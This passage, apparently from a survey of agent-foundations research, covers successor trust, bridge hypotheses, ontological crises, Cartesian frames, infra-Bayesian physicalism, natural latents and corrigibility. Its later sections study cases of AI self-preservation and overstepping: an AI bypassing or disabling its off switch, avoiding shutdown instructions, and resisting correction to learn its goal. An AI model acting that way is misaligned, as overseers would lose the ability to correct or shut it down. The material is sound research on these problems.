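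Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result about tests is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. In practice, a designer has to choose which of the two guarantees to give up. A test can avoid every false approval by requiring a proof that the update is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, for example, rewrites its code only after proving that the change raises its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that a test of this kind must miss infinitely many improvements. A program can list every update that has such a proof, but no program can list every improvement, because that would require recognising all the programs that run forever.

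Missing some improvements seems acceptable, since an agent that designs its own successors can choose designs it can assess. The Löbian obstacle is harder to accept because it prevents a proof-based agent from approving even an exact copy of itself.

Limiting time and the number of proposals restores both guarantees in a weaker form. If each program gets at most T steps and there are at most B proposals, the search can try every proposal. The program q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than T steps. But the search now measures only what a program achieves within T steps.

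Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong over repeated updates, even if nobody is trying to deceive the test. Suppose the first program solves ten tasks correctly but takes slightly too long on each, so its true score is 10 but its measured score is 0. The next version solves one task quickly, gets another wrong, and still solves the other eight slowly. Its measured score rises to 1 while its true score falls to 9. After five such updates, all approved by the test, both scores are 5, and the program solves half as many tasks as the original. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but it is an open question how quickly losses can build up if the source of the updates adapts to the testing schedule.

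### Whether anyone needs to solve this in advance

Paul Christiano argues in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that trust in successors is not an especially important problem to work on now. Suppose an AI shares our values and is as good as people are at estimating things. When it considers building a successor, it has to estimate the value of doing so, as it would any other quantity. If such estimates aren't systematically too high or too low, it will weigh the successor correctly. On this view, researchers will either solve the problem on the way to building human-level AI or can safely leave it to that AI.

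Christiano considers the objection that small risks add up over a long series of self-modifications, so each change would have to be almost perfectly safe. He replies that only tens of changes matter, not billions, because ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as capable, and by then it can do the safety work better than its designers could. The errors to worry about are also unusual, because they leave a program working almost as intended while changing its goals and giving it a reason to hide the change. He expects these to be easier to avoid than bugs in general, partly because earlier versions of the system can monitor the new one.

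Another objection is that an AI built without some valid form of reasoning might regard that reasoning as an error and design successors that reject it too. Christiano doubts this because an agent that wants to make accurate predictions will adopt whatever forms of reasoning produce them. He thinks people trust their own reasoning because of its track record and need no axiom to do so. An agent could similarly treat its past judgements as evidence, like the opinion of a wise colleague, and overrule them when it learned something new.

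In a reply, *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Benja Fallenstein partly agrees. Fallenstein describes a plan in which people build an AI that is as good as a person at mathematical philosophy and let it improve itself tens of times, until it is perhaps 10 or 100 times as capable. The improved AI then designs a decision-making framework reliable enough for much faster self-improvement. Fallenstein's main doubt is whether people can build a first system that is capable enough for this and that they know is aligned with their goals.

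That doubt concerns the premise of Christiano's argument. An AI that estimates well but has slightly wrong values will choose successors that serve those values, and the better it estimates, the more reliably it will preserve the error. Demski's work with Berns is a small example of the delegation Christiano had in mind, and it partly supports both of them. The AI model produced proofs about trust quickly, but Demski still expected to spend weeks working out for himself which of them had any useful bearing on trusting an AI.

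## Representing objects, facts and running computations

An agent that hands control of its dam to a successor wants the town to stay dry. The agent may model the town as streets and houses, while the successor, which knows more physics, models it as a pattern in quantum fields. "Dry" has to mean the same thing in both models. If the agent is part of the world, it also has to model the computer it runs on and the results of computations that nobody has finished.

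### Connecting physics with the agent's inputs

A physical theory describes things like particles and fields, but an agent's evidence arrives in another form, such as colour values from a camera. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* calls a belief about how the two are connected a bridge hypothesis. Its example is an imaginary agent named Cai, which receives four colours at a time, each cyan, yellow or magenta. Cai believes that it is the centre tile of a 3 × 3 grid, that every tile is black, white or grey, and that the colours show the four tiles next to it.

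Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen so far.

- **Hypothesis A:** black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but there are exceptions in which a white tile turns black or a black tile turns white.
- **Hypothesis B:** the colours are the same, except that a grey tile directly above Cai looks cyan. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else ever changes.

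Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge and hypothesis B has the simpler physics. They predict different colours in future, so Cai can't pick the simplest physics first and work out the bridge afterwards. If Cai didn't penalise complicated bridges, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to some complex experience. If bridges had to be extremely simple, Cai would conclude that the world is made of objects shaped just like its experiences.

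The designers could instead give the agent one fixed bridge rule. They would then have to be certain of the true laws of physics and of how the agent's hardware works, and the rule could fail as soon as someone replaced the camera. As well as bridges for its senses, an agent needs bridges that connect its decisions with the movements they cause, and its internal readings, such as its memory use, with the state of its hardware.

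AIXI has no separate bridge hypotheses, because each of its programs outputs the agent's observations directly. As a result, some very strange hypotheses have short programs. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of an agent that believes the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, will double if every pixel of its camera records the same colour. This condition is very short when written in terms of the agent's inputs. If it adds 20 bits to the program, the strange hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and no evidence counts against it until the pixels all match, for example because a towel covers the camera. In a theory that describes the camera as an arrangement of particles, the same exception would take far more bits.

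### When better physics leaves out the goal

Goals also need to be connected to physics. Suppose an agent wants as much diamond as possible, and its first theory of physics treats carbon atoms as tiny solid balls. If it then adopts quantum field theory, its model of the world improves, but its utility function still refers to balls, which the new model doesn't contain. Peter de Blanc named this problem an ontological crisis in 2011.

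De Blanc proposed a repair for models with finitely many states. The agent maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, chosen so that the two models behave as similarly as possible. It then values each new state at the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. For example, suppose a robot models its corridor as two positions, worth 0 and 1, then discovers that there are three. The two ends keep their old values. If the middle position maps to each end with probability 1/2, it is worth 0.5.

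This method gives an answer even when the old objects never existed. An agent that wanted to maximise phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things released, would get a value for every state of modern chemistry, and it is hard to say what would make those values right. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel also objected in 2021 that a map from physics to the things an agent values is itself a bridge rule, so it allows the same simple exceptions. For example, the agent could take seriously the idea that the fine-structure constant will double if every paperclip is red.

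### Tables of options

Cartesian frames describe only what an agent could do and leave out physics. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair. If both sets are finite, we can write the frame as a table. In the paper's example, an agent sees the weather and then decides whether to carry an umbrella.

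| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The agent can ensure a property of the world if some row contains only worlds with that property, and can prevent it if some row contains no such worlds. The agent controls a property if it can both ensure and prevent it. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, and also whether "it has an umbrella if and only if it rains" is true.

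The agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that gives the same result as the first when the property is true and the same result as the second when it is false. This agent observes rain. For instance, it can combine "always carry it" and "never carry it" into "carry it only in rain". If it had to decide before seeing the weather, the table would have only its top two rows and the agent would observe nothing about the weather.

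No agent can both control and observe the same property if the environment has at least one option. Suppose that in some column, option a makes a property true and option b makes it false. If the agent observed the property, it would have an option that acts like b when the property is true and like a when it is false. In that column, this option would make the property false if it was true and true if it was false, which is impossible. An observed property therefore has the same truth value throughout each column. A controlled property is true throughout one row and false throughout another, so it takes both values in every column and cannot be observed.

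Garrabrant then adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so all four rows in that column lead to the same world. The agent now controls nothing, because the meteor could upset any guarantee it makes about umbrellas. It still counts as observing the meteor, even though it would never exist to see it. The definitions therefore describe how the agent's options combine and don't require the agent to receive any signal.

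The same world can have many frames. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, point out that we can treat a whole company as one agent, or its sales department as the agent and the rest of the company as part of the environment. We can also change the level of description by replacing each world in the table with a coarser one. If we record only whether the agent gets wet, the row for "never carry it" becomes "wet, dry" and the row for "always carry it" becomes "dry, dry". The agent can then ensure that it stays dry but can't ensure that it gets wet.

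A utility function defined on the coarse worlds also applies to the detailed ones if someone has supplied a map from detailed worlds to coarse ones. An agent in an ontological crisis lacks this map.

Frames have no built-in order of events. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) adds one by dividing a finite set of worlds into factors. Factors are questions about the world for which every combination of answers fits exactly one world, such as "is there an umbrella?" and "is it raining?" The history of a question is the smallest set of factors that settles it, and one question comes before another if its history is only part of the other's. Rain therefore comes before getting wet, which depends on both factors. Questions whose histories share no factors are orthogonal, which means they are independent under every probability distribution that treats the factors as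 independent. We can therefore sometimes infer the order of events from statistics without deciding in advance which variables matter. Orthogonality also gives a new test of observation. An agent can treat an event as observed if its choice doesn't affect whether the event happens and, when the event doesn't happen, doesn't affect anything the agent cares about. The agent in counterfactual mugging fails this test for heads, because its response to heads determines what it wins on tails.

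### Which computations the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, includes mathematical facts in the model of the world. It is based on Knightian uncertainty, which is represented by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, someone who knows nothing about the mix of balls in an urn might allow any probability of drawing red, from 0 to 1. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by its worst expected loss over the set, where loss is negative utility. If a bet costs $1 when the ball is red, its worst expected loss is $1.

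The theory builds a hypothesis about the world in four steps.

1. List the programs that matter, including the agent's own. A computational universe assigns an output to each of them. Most of these assignments are wrong, because they include every conceivable mistake, such as 7 × 9 = 42.
2. Choose a set of physical states. One hypothesis may describe the world with fields and another with the cells of a grid.
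3. Form a set of probability distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. This set expresses what the agent believes about physics, about mathematics and about how they are related.
4. Apply the bridge transform, which adds a third item, α, to each pair. It is the set of computational universes that the physical state leaves open.

A program is running somewhere in the universe if every member of α gives it the same output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses 7 × 9 as an example of a program that isn't running. If α contains one computational universe where the answer is 16 and another where it is 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has worked it out mentally or on a working calculator, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

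The bridge transform allows a triple (y, α, x) if y belongs to α and the original hypothesis allows (y′, x) for every y′ in α. In the probabilistic version, for every rule that maps computational universes to computational universes, applying the rule to y and discarding the cases where the result is outside α must leave something that belongs to the original hypothesis. Discarding cases loses probability, so the sets must also include "contributions", which are like distributions except that their probabilities may sum to less than 1.

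A simple example is a universe that contains a screen showing 0 or 1, and a single program that outputs one bit. The agent knows nothing about the program's output but believes that the screen displays it, so its hypothesis allows only output 0 with screen 0 and output 1 with screen 1. If the program were not running, α would contain both outputs. We could then change the output from 0 to 1 and leave the screen at 0, which the hypothesis doesn't allow. So α contains only the actual output, and the program must be running.

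Now suppose the screen is stuck at 0 whatever the program outputs. Changing the output from 0 to 1 gives another pair that the hypothesis allows, so α can contain both outputs, and the program may not be running.

In an intermediate case, the screen shows the right output 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%. This is equivalent to a screen that copies the program's output with probability 0.8 and otherwise shows the result of a fair coin toss. Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform then allows the probability that the program is not running to be as high as 0.2, but no higher.

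### Why a single distribution makes the question trivial

The transform gives the wrong result if the agent uses ordinary probabilities. Suppose the screen is stuck at 0 and the agent gives each output probability 1/2. Nothing depends on the program, so it should be allowed not to run. To test this, let α contain both outputs and apply the rule that changes every output to 0. Output 0 now has probability 1, but the agent's only distribution gives it 1/2, so the test fails. The only full distributions that pass are those in which α contains just the actual output, so the program counts as running even though it doesn't affect the screen.

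Under Knightian uncertainty, the agent's set includes a distribution that assigns probability 1 to output 0, and the test succeeds. Contributions that sum to less than 1 allow a small exception for ordinary probabilities. If a program has n equally likely outputs, such contributions allow a probability of up to 1/n that physics leaves its output completely open.

The agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own choice. To evaluate a policy, it keeps only the possibilities in which its program follows that policy, and calculates the worst expected loss. If it used a single distribution that gave a 1% chance to an action with a loss of 0.9, the possibilities it kept would have a total probability of 0.01 and an expected loss of only 0.009. The action would look attractive just because the agent was unlikely to take it. Dividing by the action's probability would correct this, but that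 is impossible when the probability is zero, as in the five-and-ten problem. If the agent is completely uncertain about what it will do, its set of distributions includes one in which it certainly takes the action, so the worst expected loss is 0.9.

Kosoy and Appel add a condition that makes their agent less updateless than a UDT agent. A policy has to match the program's output only for histories in which the universe really ran the agent's earlier decisions, so the agent isn't responsible for what a copy with false memories would do. They adopted this condition because an agent that can't trust its own memory can't learn, but they described it as tentative.

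An agent of this kind locates itself in the world by working out which inputs its program is running on. It needs no separate rule about its camera, so the hypothesis about the towel loses its advantage. The agent can also use its own existence as evidence. If a theory implies that the agent's program never runs, its policy makes no difference under that theory, so the theory has little influence on its choices. The same test for running programs might help an AI identify its makers.

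The agent's losses depend on which computations run and on their outputs, which suggests a way to handle ontological crises. An agent that values diamond can use a program that simulates the physics that defines "diamond". It counts the diamond in a simulated history only if the universe runs the computations that produce that history. If atoms turn out to be patterns in a field rather than little balls, but behave the same way, the old program still applies. Kosoy and Appel did not know how to extend this to a definition based on physics that involves chance.

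### Computations the agent would rather avoid

With the stuck screen, the transform allows both that the program is running and that it isn't. If α contains only the actual output, any change to the output falls outside α, so the test discards it and finds nothing wrong. The transform never rules out that every program is running. Kosoy and Appel's reason for this is that a closer look at the universe might reveal some fine detail that depends on the program, such as a memory chip behind the screen. Because the transform allows for such details from the start, learning about them only narrows the agent's beliefs.

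This leads to the monotonicity principle. Suppose the program simulates a person in pain, and the agent can leave the computer off or switch it on. The table shows the worst expected loss for an agent that wants the program not to run and for one that wants it to run.

| What the agent wants | Computer off | Computer on |
|---|---|---|
| The program not to run | 1 | 1 |
| The program to run | 1 | 0 |

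An agent that wants to prevent a program from running can't rule out that the program is running somewhere else, so it expects the worst whatever it does and has no reason to leave the computer off. Only a preference for running the program affects its choice. For a selfish agent, this makes death the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of the agent can never make things worse.

People don't have such preferences, because they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel considered several responses, including that people aren't consistent physicalists and that an agent can never be certain that death is final. They also argued that an AI with this flaw would usually still do what people want, because it would rarely have to choose between the end of everything and something worse. This argument is less reassuring for an AI that routinely runs simulations, since it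 might often have to decide whether to run one that involves suffering.

Ogren's reformulation removes the principle by defining hypotheses directly over pairs (y, α), without a physical state. In these computationalist hypotheses, the computational universe y must belong to α, and if physics leaves several computational universes open, the hypothesis must allow any of them to be the correct one. So a hypothesis cannot include the knowledge that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes it. But it can rule out that a program is running.

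Ogren defines a conservative bridge transform to derive such a hypothesis from physics. The new transform starts with everything the original transform allows and keeps only the cases where physics leaves as much open as possible. It then adds whatever the two conditions require. For the stuck screen, α now contains both outputs, so the program isn't running. An agent that wants to prevent the simulation expects a loss of 1 if it switches the computer on and 0 if it doesn't, so it leaves the computer off.

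The agent must also avoid simulating the person in pain in full detail, because that would run the program it wants to avoid. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests that it could instead use rough heuristics, which narrow down the possible results of a computation without determining the exact result.

Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only these cases but expected it to interfere with learning, and the stuck screen shows why. If the agent discovers a chip behind the screen that stores the program's output, the conservative transform switches from "not running" to "running". The original transform goes from "may be running" to "running", which only narrows the agent's earlier belief. An agent using the conservative transform therefore has to take finer theories of physics seriously from the start, or it may be confidently wrong about what its universe is computing.

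### Concepts that two agents can share

Two physicalist agents can easily compare their goals because their losses depend on the same list of computations, but people don't describe their goals this way. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept in one agent's model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another's, even if the two models are built quite differently.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each uses a hidden quantity, called a latent variable, to explain how X₁ and X₂ are related, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the exact states of two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. The regions are related because they have the same temperature. Once the temperature is known, knowing the positions of the molecules in one region gives almost no information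 about those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if Alice's can be calculated from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. They call such a latent a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent, because a thermometer gives almost the same reading in either region.

To prove this for exact latents, suppose Alice's latent equals both f(X₁) and g(X₂), and fix the value of Bob's latent. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. Since they are also always equal, they must be constant. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must be a function of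 X₂.

The theorem also holds approximately. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most of the flips were heads, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly determines what she noted about the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's note. Someone who thinks only in terms of bias can therefore translate her concept of a "mostly heads" coin with little error.

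This gives a partial answer to the problem of ontological crises. If an agent's goal refers to a natural latent, that latent will still exist in any later theory that makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and explains how they are related. The depth of a flood might be a natural latent, since it leaves evidence at every house in the street, but a private thought that leaves a trace in only one place would not be.

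The guarantee depends on the two agents agreeing on what to predict and how to divide it into parts. For many pairs X₁ and X₂, no natural latent exists. Even when one does, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents must still find out which words refer to which latents.

### What each formalism takes as basic

| Formalism | What it takes as basic | What it cannot yet express |
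|---|---|---|
| Bridge hypotheses | The agent's inputs and a physical theory | How to weigh a simple bridge against simple physics |
| Cartesian frames | The options an agent can choose from | Which options a deterministic program has |
| Finite factored sets | Independent factors of a finite set of worlds | Causes among mathematical facts |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Programs and their possible outputs | Goals defined by physics that involves chance |
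| Natural latents | Two parts of the world and shared predictions about them | Uncertainty about unfinished calculations |

A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of an agent's options, and it takes as given what would happen under each one. The five-and-ten problem shows why this is difficult to specify. A deterministic program does only one thing in a given situation, so the rows for its other options describe logical counterfactuals. The frame can represent these counterfactuals, but it gives no method for working them out.

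Garrabrant hoped to use a logical inductor's probabilities to work out which mathematical facts depend on which others. His earlier attempt failed on variables that determine one another. Factored sets can handle such variables, but they have trouble with a simple pattern. An example is the three questions of whether one remote digit of pi is even, whether another is even, and whether the two have the same parity. For someone who can't calculate the digits, the answers to any two of these questions are independent, yet together they determine the third. In a factored set, a question orthogonal to each of two others must also be orthogonal to the two taken together, so no choice of factors fits this pattern. Garrabrant expects the pattern to occur often in logical induction and considers the theory "still far from ready" for the task.

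Infra-Bayesian physicalism comes closest to a model that contains the agent, its beliefs and mathematical facts, but it doesn't determine what the agent should believe about a calculation the agent hasn't finished. Logical inductors provide such beliefs as ordinary probabilities, which the theory's bridge transform can't use properly. For example, it is sensible to give each possible value of a remote digit of pi a probability of 10%, but under the bridge transform that belief would count as strong evidence that something in the universe is computing the digit.

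## How an agent should reason about its designers

A physicalist agent can use its own existence as evidence about the world. The way its designers chose its prior and goals is also evidence, and may show that they chose badly.

### A prior chosen by a coin toss

Suppose a programmer tosses a coin to decide how optimistic a robot will be. The robot gives heads on the next coin it sees a probability of 2/3 if the programmer's coin lands heads, and 1/3 if it lands tails. The robot then learns how the programmer chose its prior.

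The economist Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, proposed a condition that this robot violates. The standard Bayesian model treats everyone's prior as fixed and known, so an agent can't be uncertain about which prior it was going to get. Hanson therefore imagines a pre-agent, which has the agent's views about where priors come from but doesn't yet know which priors anyone will receive. Its probabilities are called the pre-prior. Let pᵢ be the prior of agent i and qᵢ its pre-prior. Agent i is pre-rational if, for every event E,

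qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E).

The agent's prior must therefore match what its pre-agent would believe on learning which priors everyone had received.

Let E be "the next coin lands heads". The condition requires q(E) to be 2/3 given that the programmer chose the optimistic prior, and 1/3 given the pessimistic one. But the programmer's toss is independent of the next coin, so a sensible pre-prior gives E the same probability in both cases. The robot could be pre-rational only if it believed that the two coins were linked. A robot that started with 1/2 whichever way the toss landed could meet the condition without believing this.

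Hanson's main interest is in disagreements between people. Suppose two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, because their priors P and P′ differ. The first astronomer might accept that an infinite universe would have been just as likely if they had received each other's priors:

q₁(E | p₁ = P, p₂ = P′) = q₁(E | p₁ = P′, p₂ = P).

By the condition, the left side equals P(E) and the right side equals P′(E), so the two priors agree about E. To keep disagreeing, each astronomer must believe that the origin of their own prior made it track the truth better than the other's. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes this as believing that "my prior had special origins". Genetics gives little support for this belief. If there were a gene for optimism, a child would not be more likely to inherit it in situations where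 optimism was accurate.

### Whether the robot should change its mind

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, objected that the condition doesn't tell the robot what to do once it finds that it isn't pre-rational. The robot has broken no law of probability. If it considers the case where the programmer's coin landed the other way, it uses its own optimistic prior and gets 2/3 again, so it concludes that the pessimistic robot would have been wrong.

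An outsider would want the robot to switch to 1/2 because this would lower its average squared error. If the next coin's true chance of heads is t, the robot's squared error, averaged over the programmer's toss, is (t − 1/2)² + 1/36. Using 1/2 whichever way the toss lands would reduce this by 1/36 for any t. But the optimistic robot thinks t is 2/3, so it expects no error if it keeps its prior and an error of 1/36 if it switches to 1/2.

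Dai suggested that updateless reasoning might help. The two possible robots are so similar that if one switches to 1/2, so does the other. By the optimistic robot's standards, their average error would then fall from 1/18 to 1/36, because the pessimistic robot would otherwise have been much further from 2/3. The pessimistic robot can reason the same way. This gives either robot a reason to switch only if it cares how well the other would have done.

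In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the robot but doesn't know how to turn it into a rule. He compares the problem to a case in which cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's beliefs. The designers can write the robot's prior so that, unless the damage is too great, it repairs its beliefs when it sees evidence of a hit. That works because the designers planned for the damage. Demski also asks why a condition on pre-priors should persuade agents that don't have any. Hanson replied that a method for becoming fully rational is too hard to find all at once, but that researchers can make progress by collecting constraints. Demski accepts this as reasonable for a new idea, since John Nash also defined equilibrium without explaining how players would reach one.

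Yudkowsky rejects the idea that an agent must give up its prior whenever it finds a bias in the process that produced it. Any check on a prior relies on other assumptions, so justification has to start from some assumptions. The same evidence can also support different predictions under different priors. Suppose someone draws three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If every proportion of red was equally likely at first, the next ball is red with probability 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, the probability is 7/11. An agent could have a prior under which patterns that have held so far are likely to stop. If it were told that its predictions had always failed, it would take this as a sign that they were about to succeed.

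Yudkowsky thinks priors can be questioned. People can study how their brains evolved and find specific reasons to distrust them, even though they must use those brains to do it. On this view, the robot should change its prior if the coin toss is a reason to do so by the robot's own way of reasoning. If it isn't, no argument will persuade the robot, and its designers should have built it differently. This seems right about what can persuade an agent, but it gives designers a reason to follow Hanson's advice before they switch the agent on.

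### The off-switch game

Designers may also give an agent the wrong goal and then want to switch it off. An agent that lets people correct it or shut it down is called corrigible. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve them once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied whether an agent still has this reason when it is uncertain about its goal.

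A robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a human is considering an action worth U to that human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human lets it act if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative.

Suppose U is either 10 or −10. The table shows the expected value of acting and of waiting as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

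| Probability that U = 10 | Act at once | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. This is because the human's decision gives the robot information about U. If lightning were as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, the robot would have no reason to leave the switch exposed to it.

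The result changes if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, and the action is good with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10. The robot prefers waiting to acting only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted (e < 1 − p). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

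Designers could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, so that it defers more. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

A robot may also have good reasons to act alone if it knows things the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an AI that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

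| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code at once and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75, so the best policy sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human. Garber and colleagues also find that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. The AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, but designers will rarely know everything that a more capable AI knows.

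### When the programmers make a mistake

The off-switch game assumes that the robot has sensible beliefs about what the human wants. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studies what happens if the programmers get these beliefs wrong.

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a sign error makes the AI value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead. An AI with this error always takes the risky action, because both values are above 1, and nothing the human does can change that. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The human gains at most 2 in any other case, so would do better not to use the AI.

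Adding a shutdown instruction makes no difference if the AI decides for itself whether to obey it. If the AI's code forces it to obey that instruction, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does anything else, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI that foresees this may find a way to avoid situations where the instruction works.

One proposed remedy is to give the AI as much reward for being shut down as it would otherwise have expected. In a simple version, the AI won't avoid the button if doing so has a small drawback, but will avoid it for any small benefit, such as using the button's parts for something else. Carey prefers a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program has serious errors. The AI must also have no reason to remove the module, and he leaves open how to ensure this.

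### Fully updated deference

The last row of the first off-switch table shows a further problem. A robot gains nothing by waiting once it has learned what the human wants, and if waiting has any disadvantage, it will stop waiting before it is certain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent which expects to learn what the human wants later has a reason to resist shutdown now.

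Suppose an AI thinks that its true goal is one of U₁, U₂ and U₃. It starts to pursue U₁, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and infers that the goal must be U₂ or U₃, with equal probability. The AI could score 100 on one of these and 0 on the other, or 50 on both. People would score 60 on whichever goal is correct.

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guess between U₂ and U₃ | 50 |
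| Compromise between them | 50 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 |
| Resist, learn which is correct, then pursue it | 100, minus the cost of learning |

The AI would let people switch it off if it didn't have the option of disabling the switch, learning from other sources and then deciding. The off-switch game leaves that option out, because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot might take this option if it had other sources.

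Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI whose possible goals are making blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. If one of these really is what people want, resisting them might even serve them well, but the danger is that none of them is. The AI cares which of the three people prefer, but gives no weight to their wanting a world that isn't full of office supplies. It asks for their favourite colour, then kills them and makes red paperclips.

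An AI that is uncertain about its goal defers to people because it thinks their actions depend on the correct goal, so it can learn the goal by watching them. If designers made it believe that it could learn nothing more about the goal, it would have no reason to defer and would maximise the average of the goals it hasn't ruled out.

Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, replied that the argument depends on a prior that excludes what people actually want. An AI with a broad enough prior would stay uncertain, act cautiously and ask permission. People might also object to the AI resisting shutdown in order to learn, so it should ask about that too, unless resisting is certain to be harmless. Russell added that if the prior excluded the true goal but included one that was 0.1% different, people would probably still get at least 99.9% of the value, far more than they could achieve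 alone.

This last reply depends on how one measures the difference. Suppose the AI's utility function U′ is within ε of the true function U for every possible outcome. Let x be the best outcome under U and x′ the best under U′. Then U(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε ≥ U′(x) − ε ≥ U(x) − 2ε, so people lose at most 2ε by getting x′ instead of x. But U′ might match U in every ordinary situation and be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones, and a powerful optimiser may look for its best outcome among the unfamiliar ones.

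Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops asking once it expects to do better by acting than by gathering more evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He expects any learning rule that anyone can now state to end up far from human values. With a perfect rule, people would never need to correct the AI, but it still wouldn't let them. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky and Russell mainly disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. Russell's position is more plausible if the prior is broad and the AI learns well from imperfect people. Nobody has shown how to guarantee either condition, and Carey's example of a sign error shows that a single mistake can be enough to stop people from correcting the AI.

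### The hard problem of corrigibility

Yudkowsky's side of this debate wants an agent that accepts correction even when it calculates that it shouldn't. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that sees itself as its programmers do, as unfinished and possibly flawed, and welcomes their attempts to fix it. If it calculated that some drastic action had enormous value, it would suspect an error and ask them first.

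Ordinary uncertainty doesn't produce this attitude. An agent that is unsure of its goal, but has a formula for inferring the goal from its programmers, will apply the formula to everything it can find out about them. If it is powerful enough, it may take the programmers apart to learn more. It should also suspect that the formula is wrong, but if it treats this suspicion as just another probability, it will average over it and carry on.

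The problem might have a simple solution, because the attitude doesn't depend on the details of human values. Aliens building an AI would want it to have the same attitude, and so would an AI worried about making mistakes when building another AI. Arbital compares the required reasoning to a decision problem in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the wrong one. The agent would have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its goal would be wrong, even after allowing for that belief, and that shutting down was the only exception.

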